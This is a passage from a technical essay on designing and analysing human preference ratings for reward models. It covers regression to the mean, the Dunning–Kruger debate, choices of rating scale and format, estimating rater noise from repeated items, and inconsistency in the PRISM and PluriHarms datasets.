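On average the model is exactly right. But if a team sorts the pairs by agreement, the model will appear underconfident by 20 points on the unanimous pairs, which look like clear-cut comparisons, and overconfident by 20 points on pairs that split 3 to 2 in favour of A. The pairs don't differ in how strongly people prefer A. Adjusting the model to remove the trend would make it worse, because it would be fitted to chance variation in the five votes on each pair.

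A real team wouldn't know which answer most people prefer, so it would probably score the model on whichever answer won the vote. Answer B wins one in five of the 3 to 2 splits, and the model gives it only a 20% chance. Across all 3 to 2 splits, the model's average prediction for the winning answer is therefore 68%, and its apparent overconfidence falls to 8 points. But on unanimous pairs it still looks underconfident by 20 points.

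If true preferences vary between pairs, using more raters per pair weakens the trend. Suppose the true preference for A is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and a model predicts it exactly for each pair. The slope of apparent overconfidence on the observed vote share is then about −0.62 with five raters, −0.24 with 25 and −0.07 with 100. Extra votes reduce the chance error in the vote share used for sorting, but they don't reduce a scale-end effect. Few preference datasets have close to 25 votes per pair.

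Filtering for agreement has the same problem. If the team keeps only the unanimous pairs, its data will show 100% agreement, but five new raters would choose A on those pairs only 80% of the time on average.

### Regression that repeats in new data

The drop from 100% to 80% is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme score on a noisy measure tend to be less extreme on another measure. Juslin and colleagues distinguish two forms. Measurement regression comes from errors in the measured values, as with the five votes. Population regression comes from the true values and remains even if researchers measure everything perfectly.

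Suppose 70% of people really prefer answer A in one group of pairs and 90% in another, and a reward model predicts 75% and 85%. The model is overconfident by 5 points on the first group and underconfident by 5 on the second. The same errors would appear with new raters or with a thousand raters per pair. The model's predictions are too close together, which is called compression, and the team has good reason to correct it.

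In this example, the predictions are perfectly correlated with the true preferences. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point out that people often confuse regression to the mean with imperfect correlation. The slope of one variable on another is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations, so it can be below 1 even when the correlation is 1. This slope is the same quantity as in Merkle's condition. A high correlation between a reward model's predictions and raters' preferences therefore doesn't rule out compression.

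*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes the hard–easy effect as most likely a by-product of noisy confidence, but one of its tests shows a trend that luck in the answers can't explain. The researchers asked 11 language models to guess the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and an age they have already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers used US life tables to calculate the actual probability for each guess, and measured difficulty by the probability for the best possible guess. Neither probability depends on a sample of right and wrong answers, so they have no chance error in common.

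Overconfidence still rose with difficulty. For each extra point of difficulty, it rose by an average of 0.17 points in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and by 0.73 points in ordinary chat models. On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance of success was 9.6%. Because the models' guesses were close to the best possible, a slope of 0.73 means chat models' confidence rose by only about a quarter of a point for each one-point rise in the actual chance of success. The bottom of the scale may have pushed up some of the lowest confidence ratings, but much of the trend looks like population regression. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

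A trend that repeats in new data may still not have the psychological cause that researchers propose. Some psychologists attribute overconfidence to people searching their memory for evidence that supports their answer. But people start to look underconfident once accuracy passes 75%, and Juslin and colleagues ask whether they are then supposed to search for contrary evidence instead. Population regression requires only that confidence follow accuracy imperfectly, which many processes could cause.

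### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

Psychologists have had much the same argument about the Dunning–Kruger effect, the claim that people with little skill greatly overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, logic and grammar and sorted them into quarters by score. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

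Krueger and Mueller (2002) replied that regression to the mean, together with most people's belief that they are better than average, would produce this pattern even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging their own ability. Regression alone would make low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves by similar amounts. The better-than-average belief raises everyone's self-rating, which increases the error for low scorers and reduces it for high scorers. Magnus and Peresetsky describe a later simulation that reproduced the typical graph using two random variables with a correlation of just 0.19.

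Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for patterns that regression to the mean wouldn't produce. If self-ratings merely follow ability imperfectly, they should scatter evenly around a straight line. If unskilled people are unusually poor judges of themselves, their ratings should scatter more widely than other people's, and the line may bend. To check the scatter with the Glejser test, a researcher fits a line predicting self-rated from measured intelligence, then correlates each person's absolute distance from the line with their measured intelligence. A clearly negative correlation would support Dunning and Kruger. Among 929 people, the correlation was −0.05, and the relation between self-rated and measured intelligence was linear.

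In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objects to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted self-ratings into IQ scores. Participants compared themselves with other people by marking one of 25 boxes, which the researchers converted in equal steps to IQs from 40 to 160. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, the 99th percentile, but Hiller thinks someone who marks it probably means roughly the 80th percentile, or an IQ of about 112. The equal steps shrink errors at the low end and inflate them at the high end. If a person at the 15th percentile marks box 10, the recorded error is half a point, but it would be 11.5 points under Hiller's conversion. If a person at the 85th percentile marks box 23, the recorded error is 34.5 points, but it would be 3.5 under Hiller's conversion.

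This matters because stretching part of a scale can straighten a curve or even out the scatter. But Hiller did not rerun the tests on the original data, and acknowledges that reading the boxes as percentiles is an untested assumption. The objection makes the null result unreliable but does not show that the opposite is true. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, a later study using the same test, found a significant negative correlation for verbal intelligence (−0.17), but none for general, numerical or spatial intelligence.

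Feld and colleagues addressed the shared error directly. Krueger and Mueller had already sorted people by one test, measured their overestimation on another, and found no effect. But the sorting test was noisy too, and noise in the sorting variable flattens any slope. The correlation between people's scores on repeated tests was only 0.17 for the hard test and 0.56 for the easy one.

To avoid both problems, Feld and colleagues asked economics students to predict their grade four weeks before an exam, and used their first-year grades as a second measure of skill. They divided the covariance between overestimation and first-year grades by the covariance between exam grades and first-year grades. Luck in the exam should be unrelated to grades from at least eight months earlier, so it should not affect either covariance.

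Among 67 students, the correction reduced the slope from −0.77 to −0.60, so some of the original trend was an artefact, but most of it remained. A slope of −0.60 means that predicted grades rose by only 0.4 points for each extra point of skill. This is strong population regression, but we can't tell from the slope whether weak students lack insight or most students predict a respectable grade.

Magnus and Peresetsky attribute the whole pattern to the limits of the scale. They fitted a model of random error with these limits to 665 Moscow students' predictions of their exam grades and report a near-perfect fit. But that fit requires an error of about 30 points, while the differences between the students' predictions and grades had a standard deviation of only 13. They also estimate an error of about 13 points, but it fits strong students less well. Their model also assumes that luck doesn't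 affect exam grades, so it can't separate the effect of the scale's limits from a linear dependency.

In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, a reply to critics, Dunning (2022) cites Feld and colleagues' result as evidence that the effect survives. He also cites two studies by other researchers, each with more than 3,500 people, in which the best-fitting model was one where poor performers are worse at judging whether their answers are right. These studies are better evidence for his explanation than any graph that groups people into quarters by score, because they compare specific accounts of how people judge themselves.

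Dunning adds that the misjudgments are real whatever produces them. This is true of population regression, and a student who expected a B− and got a D+ did misjudge their grade. But they may have misjudged their ability by less, since part of the gap may be bad luck in the exam. In the five-vote example, the entire gap is due to luck, and the reward model made no error.

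## Choosing the response format

A team that is still designing its rating task has some control over which prompts these distortions affect, because the prompts most affected under one format may be unaffected under another. Some formats also make the distortions easier to detect. No format is free of them, since raters make errors on every scale.

### Single ratings or comparisons

Asking raters to compare two good answers avoids the scale's ceiling, which compresses their ratings. In the worked example, the ceiling shrank the rated gap on the easy prompt, although both pairs had a latent difference of 0.8 points. If the same raters compare the answers directly, and each private judgment still has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. A rater then picks the better answer with probability $\Phi(0.8/\sqrt{2})$, or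 about 71%, for both pairs. Comparing also cancels severity, a rater's general tendency to score lower than others do, because a harsh rater is harsh on both answers.

Comparisons work less well for large differences. With the same error, raters pick the better answer 98.3% of the time when the latent difference is 3 points and 99.8% of the time when it is 4. Five raters would be unanimous on 92% of the 3-point pairs and 99% of the 4-point pairs, so their votes barely distinguish the two. Using comparisons therefore moves the problem from easy prompts to pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

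Asking raters how much better one answer is than the other recovers some of this information, but the scale for that comparison is also bounded. On a scale from −3 to +3, a rater who believes the difference is +2.8 reports +2.49 on average. This shortfall of 0.31 is the same as for an answer at 4.8 on the 1 to 5 scale.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats on the same people. Fifteen experts rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, then compared them in pairs with a tie option. The experts could consult reference paintings for the levels of the scale while rating, yet the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of the direct comparisons, but on 28.7% when the researchers converted the ratings into choices between the same pairs. Some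 of that difference may come from practice, because the experts always rated first and already knew the paintings when they compared them.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that raters were faster and agreed more when making comparisons than when giving direct ratings. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes AI judges of speech whose preferences showed up in comparisons but not in their whole-number scores.

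The two formats can also disagree. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that about 60% of judgments changed when people compared answers instead of rating them. Many of these changes probably involve ties, since 40.8% of rating pairs were tied, as were 30.9% of comparisons. When one answer had the higher rating, the comparison also favored it more often than not.

Comparisons can take a long time because the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of items. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating. Rankings from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's ranking, against 0.910 for rankings from three experts' ratings. The team concludes that comparisons get more information from each expert. Per hour, though, ratings look better, since one expert's comparisons took about seven hours and three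 experts' ratings took under an hour and a half. This is only a rough calculation, because a ranking from three members of a five-person panel will naturally be closer to the panel's ranking than a ranking from one member.

Comparisons can order paintings but can't show how high each should be rated, so Zhao and colleagues used them only for the order. They set the level with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and chose these anchors from levels 2, 3 and 4 because 1 and 5 are the ends of the scale. A team that needs both order and level could use this design with far fewer comparisons.

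### The number of points

The psychologist Leonard Simms complained in the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019) that researchers "almost never collect data on the response options" and rely on lore instead.

Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated how the number of points on a scale affects its ratings. They gave each imaginary person a true score, added random error, and turned the result into a rating using evenly spaced thresholds, the cut-points between categories. If the error was the same on every scale, the ratings tracked the true scores much better as the scale grew to about 4 to 6 points. The gains levelled off between 5 and 10 points, and even 100 points did no harm. If the error grew with the number of points, the best number was 7, 5 or 4, depending on how fast the error grew.

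Those last three numbers depend on growth rates the team assumed. In the steepest case, the error grows tenfold between 2 points and 20, and at 20 points it is twice as large as the real differences between people. Evidence from real respondents is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite one study in which a slider version of a personality questionnaire did worse than a six-point version. In another, people reported their moods six times a day, and the slider reports correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health than seven-point reports did. A team could find out which format works better for its own raters by having them judge some answers twice in each format.

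The simulation also places the average person in the middle of the scale. But on easy prompts, most answers are rated near the top, so a five-point scale may work like a two-point one. A team with many easy prompts would probably gain more from splitting the top category, say into "good enough to send" and "hard to improve", than from adding points across the whole scale.

Extra points on a rating scale are worth having only if a later step uses them. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. The questions were about social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics at family gatherings, not about AI answers. The team split the raters into two groups and tried to predict the spread of answers in one group from the answers of a few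 members of the other.

Two methods estimate the spread of answers to a question from only a few known answers. Regularized averaging takes the spread of the known answers and pulls it towards the typical spread across all questions. The other method trains a small neural network to predict the spread from the individual answers. The network matched averaging with about 54% fewer raters on the 11-point scale and about 44% fewer on a 5-point scale. On binary answers, it needed about 17 raters to match averaging with 18.

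This is because averaging uses only part of each answer. To predict how many people will score a question at −1 or below, it counts how many of the known raters did so and ignores how low their scores were. A network can use the exact scores, which binary answers don't provide, to learn that one rater is usually harsh and that a −1 from that person is relatively favorable.

The savings shrink once the network's training data is included. Kagrecha and colleagues put the overall saving at about 20% in an example with a 5-point scale and a loss closer to the one used for reward models. Their raters used only an 11-point scale, and the team merged those answers to make the binary and 5-point versions. The experiment therefore shows what information coarser recording loses, but it can't show whether people make more errors on finer scales. Developers who collect graded comparisons and reduce them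 to wins and losses before training are in the binary case, where better aggregation hardly helps.

Raters may also ignore most of the points on a scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write peer-review questions about scientific papers. In a pilot, the team themselves scored questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through the annotation, more than 85% of the scores were 1 or 5. The team then switched to scoring each criterion 0 or 1, to reduce ambiguity and focus on whether a question met the standard at all.

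Switching to a scale of 0 and 1 was reasonable, since the middle of the old scale held so little information. But scores can pile up at both ends either because the criteria are yes-or-no matters or because the items are very good or very bad. If the items are the cause, the new scale will fail as they become more similar. The new scale also has only two values, so every error on a question that deserves a 1 lowers its average. Questions from the weakest model in the study averaged 0.05 out of a possible 3 across the criteria, so an even worse model could hardly have scored lower.

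### A midpoint or none

Designers of graded comparisons disagree about whether to offer a neutral option. Kagrecha and colleagues list five well-known projects, four of which include a zero on their scales. The exception, Anthropic's 2022 work on its early assistant, used the eight-point scale that Lambert describes.

Removing the midpoint doesn't make raters see a difference. Wang and colleagues collected the HelpSteer2 comparisons without a midpoint, and many still averaged zero. A rater who can't see a difference has to choose at random or by habit. Unlike random choices, habits don't cancel out over many votes. Zhao and colleagues' experts all chose the painting labelled A in more than half of comparisons (52.8% to 70.0%), even though they could declare a tie. If the team assigned the labels at random, this is a position habit, and it would probably be stronger without the tie option.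 Showing each pair in both orders, to different raters, stops the habit from favouring either answer.

A midpoint has its own problem because raters differ widely in how often they choose it. In Zhao and colleagues' study, some experts never declared a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The team suspects that frequent ties hide real differences, although these experts may have found the paintings harder to compare.

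How the developer handles ties also matters. Suppose four of ten raters prefer answer A, none prefers B and six see no difference. The usual loss leaves out the ties, so every remaining vote is for A and no finite reward gap fits best. Kagrecha and colleagues describe a variant that counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, which gives A 70% of the vote and a reward gap of about 0.85. Leaving out ties can therefore make a close pair look like the most clear-cut comparison in the dataset. Offering a midpoint and counting ties as half votes seems the safer choice for most teams.

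### Numbers, words and sliders

The numbers on a scale can influence people's answers. In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group of people how large the number 9 is, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and asked another group about 221. The average rating was higher for 9 than for 221. Birnbaum argued that people think of a different context for each number, so 9 seems large among single digits and 221 seems small among three-digit numbers.

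Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced the result to the response scale. They repeated the experiment with the original scale and with a slider that showed no numbers, then in a second experiment with a scale from 1 to 1,000:

| Response scale | Average rating of 9 | Average rating of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, numbered | 6.10 | 4.51 |
| Slider without numbers, recorded as 1 to 10 | 2.61 | 3.79 |
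| 1 to 1,000, numbered | 29 | 218 |

On the 1 to 10 scale, 54.5% of people rated the number 9 as a 9. They seem to have compared it with the numbers on the scale, which they couldn't do with 221 because the scale stops at 10.

Leong and colleagues think this confusion is unlikely in ordinary experiments, and raters of AI answers will seldom have a number to copy. Birnbaum's broader warning, that a single rating depends on what the rater compares the item with, is more relevant to them. A further test supported it. On the slider without numbers, people rated 9 above 009, and −2 above 2, when a different group judged each number, because the item itself can suggest the comparison. Similarly, someone who rates only bedtime stories and someone who rates only legal briefs may both answer "good" while using different standards. Giving every rater a mix of prompts reduces this risk, and comparing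 only answers to the same prompt reduces it further.

A comparative question doesn't guarantee a comparative answer. Moore (2007), in *When good = better than average*, showed 114 people two scores from a ten-question quiz, either 8 and 9 on an easy quiz or 1 and 2 on a hard one. They rated how Person A did compared with Person B, and how B did compared with A, on a scale from 1 to 7 with "same" at 4. The two ratings should average 4 whatever the scores.

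With the labels "much worse" and "much better", the average was 4.27 for the easy quiz and 3.96 for the hard one. On average, people rated each of two good scores as better than the other. With the labels "3 points worse" and "3 points better", the averages were 4.03 and 3.97, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People evidently could compare the scores correctly, but when the labels were vague, their opinion of the scores themselves also affected their answers.

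The bias is only about a quarter of a point, but it varies with difficulty, so an analyst could mistake it for a real interaction. This is a particular risk when the question asks how one answer compares with the other, as in "How does the new model's answer compare with the old one's?" On easy prompts, where both answers are good, raters could favor the new model merely because its answer is good. "Which answer is better?" is probably safer because it doesn't single out either answer.

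The quality of a poem has no unit like quiz points, but designers can often ask raters for something more concrete than a grade. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people rated generated images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from visual faults. They agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When people marked the faulty regions with a brush instead, alpha was 0.82, though it could plausibly be as low as 0.56. The improvement is large, although the two figures measure agreement on different tasks.

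### Half-range or full-range probability

If raters state probabilities, the choice of range matters most for near-ties. If a rater considers two answers equally good and their response error has a standard deviation of 14 points, their stated confidence averages about 56% on the half range (50–100%), because error can only push it above 50%. On the full range (0–100%), error goes both ways and the average stays at 50%, assuming the error is no larger on the wider scale.

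This advantage disappears if an analyst converts each full-range number back into a choice and a confidence. A report of 36% for answer B becomes 64% for answer A, and the same rater's average confidence after conversion is about 61%, worse than on the half range. The formats don't differ near certainty, since a rater who is privately sure reports about 94% on average on both. That corresponds to a reward gap of only about 2.8.

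The full range is therefore better for training targets, as long as it is not folded. The half range is better for checking calibration, because it is the only format where response error produces a warning sign at the low end.

### Artefacts by format

| Format | Artefact it invites | Sign that it has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Single ratings | Good answers look too similar | Gaps shrink near the top of the scale, but comparisons of the same answers still separate them |
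| Plain comparisons | Large differences look alike | Most pairs are unanimous |
| Graded comparisons | Scale-end effect at "much better"; absolute quality leaks in | Grades pile up at the extremes; ratings of A against B and B against A don't cancel out |
| Very few points | Floor or ceiling | Different models get nearly the same score |
| Many points or a slider | More response error | Repeated ratings scatter more than on a coarser scale |
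| No midpoint | Habit decides near-ties | Raters favour one position |
| Midpoint | Close pairs look clear-cut if training ignores ties | Few votes remain on a pair, all for one answer |
| Half-range probability | Too much confidence on near-ties | People who state 50% are right more often than that |
| Full-range probability | Error looks like overconfidence | Statements near 0% and 100% are both too extreme, though real overconfidence looks the same |

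## Measuring how noisy the raters are

To predict the size of a scale-end effect, a team needs to know how large its raters' response error is ($s$ in the cut-off formula). It can't estimate the error from most preference datasets because each rater judges each answer only once.

### Why single ratings aren't enough

Suppose a rater scores many answers once each, and the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. If response error is unrelated to latent quality and the ratings are far from the ends of the scale, the variances add up:

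$$\text{Var}(\text{ratings}) = \text{Var}(\text{latent quality}) + s^2$$

If a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the rater's real opinions of the answers might have a standard deviation of 20 and the response error a standard deviation of 15, since 20² + 15² = 25². But 24 and 7 would fit just as well, and having the rater score more answers once each wouldn't show which split is right.

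Adding raters doesn't show how noisy they are, because disagreement mixes response error with differences of opinion. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people rated emotional scenarios and agreed only modestly. When the researchers split each person's scenarios into two random halves, the person's departures from the consensus in one half tended to recur in the other. Random error wouldn't recur, so most of the disagreement probably reflected lasting differences between people.

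If a rater scores the same answer twice and their opinion stays the same, that opinion cancels out of the difference between the two scores. What remains is one error minus another, which has a variance of $2s^2$. The estimate is therefore

$$s = \frac{\text{SD}(\text{differences between repeats})}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the differences between a rater's repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 21 points, $s$ is about 15 points. When choosing between two answers, a rater who picks one of them with probability $p$ makes the same choice twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 68% agreement on repeats corresponds to a $p$ of 80%.

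Repeated ratings can underestimate a rater's noise if the rater remembers their first score, or overestimate it if they have changed their mind. Error also looks smaller near the ends of the scale, because scores can't go past them. If a rater privately puts answers at 95 out of 100 and their response error has a standard deviation of 15 points, their repeated scores would suggest an error of only about 10. It is better to repeat answers from the middle of the scale, and to pick them using other people's ratings, because picking them by the rater's own first score would introduce regression to the mean.

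### Designing the repeats

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether raters have stable preferences before training on them. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters make 2,000 judgments each at 50 cents a judgment, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

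They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to describe a group but not an individual. With 20 repeats, the standard error of $s$ is about 16%, so a rater with a true error of 15 points could easily appear to have one of 11 or 19. Pooling 20 raters reduces the standard error to about 4%, if they are all similarly noisy. Small samples also make estimates from choices imprecise. The 58.6% repeat rate for "slightly better" preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from only 29 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%.

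Each rater should see the items in a different random order. Otherwise, tiredness or a contrast with the previous item will affect everyone's rating of the same item and look like a property of that item. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay with the two answers in reverse order. Each person's ratings were highly stable, but people agreed poorly with one another about similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33). This suggests that they understood "similar" differently rather than that they were careless. But if the ratings had been unstable, the team couldn't have told whether the delay or the reversal was responsible.

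Rewording some items tests whether raters respond to the wording or to the substance. The new version must keep the same criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete", which adds a second one. Ratings of reworded items also contain response error, so they will differ from the original ratings even if the wording has no effect. A team therefore needs exact repeats as well, and should attribute to the wording only the variation beyond that found in the repeats.

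### Inconsistency in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, the slider ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected, and in *PluriHarms*, a dataset of harm ratings from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026). For *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts once, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer them.

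Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms repeats items by design, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset, and took a difference that large to indicate more than ordinary noise. But if differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, 32% of them exceed one standard deviation in either direction, whatever its size. Ordinary noise would therefore produce an inconsistency rate of about a third.

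The PluriHarms figure also includes differences that raters were right to report. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged four to differ in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other what personal details it records. The average harm rating was 28 for the first and 51 for the second. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29.2% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

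The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix reports an inconsistency rate of 54.9% among 43,933 pairs, using the same minimum similarity between prompts. This larger pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, since up to four models answered each opening prompt, and different answers often deserve different ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. This is close to the rate in the larger pool, so it may have the same problem.

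For a stricter test, they kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs with exactly the same prompt, answer and model. This left 44 cases, with differences from 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. In the most striking one, a person said "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person rated that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the cases into four types:

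| Type | Meaning | Cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference but answers anyway | 25 (57%) | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen raters |
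| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not be settled | 1 (2%) | Use for training |

In this scheme, the greeting is an example of a non-attitude. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This counts as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Two people gave middling or high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, and the researchers count those scores as measurement artefacts.

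These cases show that very large inconsistencies occur, but not how common they are. The researchers selected only pairs that differed by at least 15 points and don't report how many identical pairs received similar ratings, so nobody can calculate $s$. The two ratings in some pairs may also have been made seconds apart. After the opening turn, Kirk and colleagues' participants rated two replies from the same model side by side, and the model could have produced the same reply twice. Four of the nine published examples include a rating of exactly 50, which might mean the person never moved the slider.

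The labels also depend on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues labeled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but they considered the type of content when choosing the labels, so this doesn't independently support their scheme. A person with no opinion of a greeting could produce the same ratings as someone who likes it but drags the slider carelessly, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking.

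### Objections and replies

Some researchers would handle all this with a richer noise model that has extra parameters for each rater and item. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these models but argue that the four types need different treatment, and that no model can recover a preference a person doesn't have. They add that standard noise models are badly suited to errors that lean in one direction, as they believe these do.

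A related view is that inconsistencies average out over enough ratings, so existing methods work well in practice. The researchers reply that averaging removes only random variation, and effects of wording or context may remain. They are right in principle, but their clearest example is the reactor pair, where the two versions averaged 80 and 65. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, the versions averaged 48 and 49, although 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. If wording matters there, it must push different people's ratings in opposite directions, and response error would produce the same pattern.

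Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks, and vary with content and wording. But Li and colleagues used only three attention checks, each an instruction to give a rating within a certain range. If each range covered a fifth of the scale, someone who answers 5% of items at random would pass all three almost nine times in ten. Occasional inattention could therefore explain some of the largest differences.

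The remaining objections concern cost and importance. Ghafouri and colleagues say a small set of repeats is affordable, though they don't know how few would be enough. They expect human preferences to remain important for safety, personalization and evaluation even if training comes to rely on them less. They agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they harm the resulting models.

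### Whether inconsistent raters lean one way

The claim that errors lean in one direction is based on PluriHarms. Raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as less consistent gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. The more consistent half of raters averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is linked to more permissive judgments and is not symmetric noise.

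Li and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by 13.2 points and flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures appear too high for that filter. Removing the less consistent half of the raters would raise the overall average by only about half of 13.2, or 6.6 points. For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. An appendix shows that using only the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts. Any division of the raters would also likely flip some labels, because the researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

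Ghafouri and colleagues don't test whether the ends of the scale could contribute to the correlation. A simple calculation of our own suggests that they could. Suppose every rater's response error has a standard deviation of 15 points. If someone privately puts a prompt at 50, two of their ratings of it will differ by 15 points or more about 48% of the time. If they put it at 95, this happens about 30% of the time, because the scale cuts off upward errors. A person who finds most prompts very harmful would therefore look more consistent than an equally noisy person with moderate views.

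The three equivalent pairs in an appendix show a similar pattern at the bottom of the scale:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Differ by more than 15 | Differ by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6 and 6 | 11% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48 and 49 | 37% | 22% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 80 and 65 | 42% | 24% |

An equal response error of about 17 points would make 21% of ratings differ by more than 30 points in the middle of the scale and 5% at the bottom, close to the table's first two rows. But it would also make 53% of ratings in the middle and 26% at the bottom differ by more than 15 points, far more than the table shows. The real errors are evidently not bell-shaped, and most people were steadier than this while a few were very inconsistent. The bank question may also be easier to judge. Three pairs are too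 few to tell these explanations apart.

More importantly, the correlation of −0.65 doesn't use the 15-point criterion or any repeats. For each person, Ghafouri and colleagues took the variance of their ratings across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy. They divided it by the variance expected if they had drawn the same number of that person's ratings at random:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set}}$$

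A low ratio means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm, and a careful rater should rate those differently. The ratio therefore mixes response error with real differences between prompts, as single ratings always do.

The ends of the scale can change this ratio even if raters make no errors. A lenient rater might give 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95 to five prompts on a very harmful theme, and 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 to five on a milder one. A stricter rater would score every prompt 30 points higher but can't go above 100. On the harmful theme, the lenient rater's ratio is 0.27 and the stricter rater's is 0.07, because three of the stricter rater's scores are stuck at 100. On the milder theme, the lenient rater's ratio is still 0.27, but the stricter rater's is 0.42. The effect on the overall correlation therefore depends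 on how many themes lie near the top of the scale.

Scale-end effects are unlikely to explain the whole 13-point difference in average ratings. Doubling the response error from 15 points to 30 would lower a person's average rating by about 4 points for prompts they would rate 80 without error, and by about 6 for prompts they would rate 95. The difference probably also reflects how strict people are, unless some raters answered largely at random. Removing the "inconsistent" half could therefore remove lenient opinions as well as noise, and the ratio doesn't measure how much of each is removed.

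### Questions with known answers

Questions with known answers can reveal that a rater has consistently misunderstood the task, a problem that repeating questions can't expose. They also help to estimate the lapse rate, the share of responses that a rater gives at random regardless of what they are judging. Suppose a rater guesses between two answers when their attention lapses and otherwise gets clear-cut comparisons right. They will get about half of their lapses wrong, so if they fail 4% of clear-cut questions, their lapse rate is about 8%.

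In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend known-answer questions that look like the rest of the task. They asked 90 people to choose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which determined whether they received a bonus. Half of the people saw these two as ordinary comparisons with a very clear answer, while the other half saw the same comparisons with an instruction to pick a particular answer.

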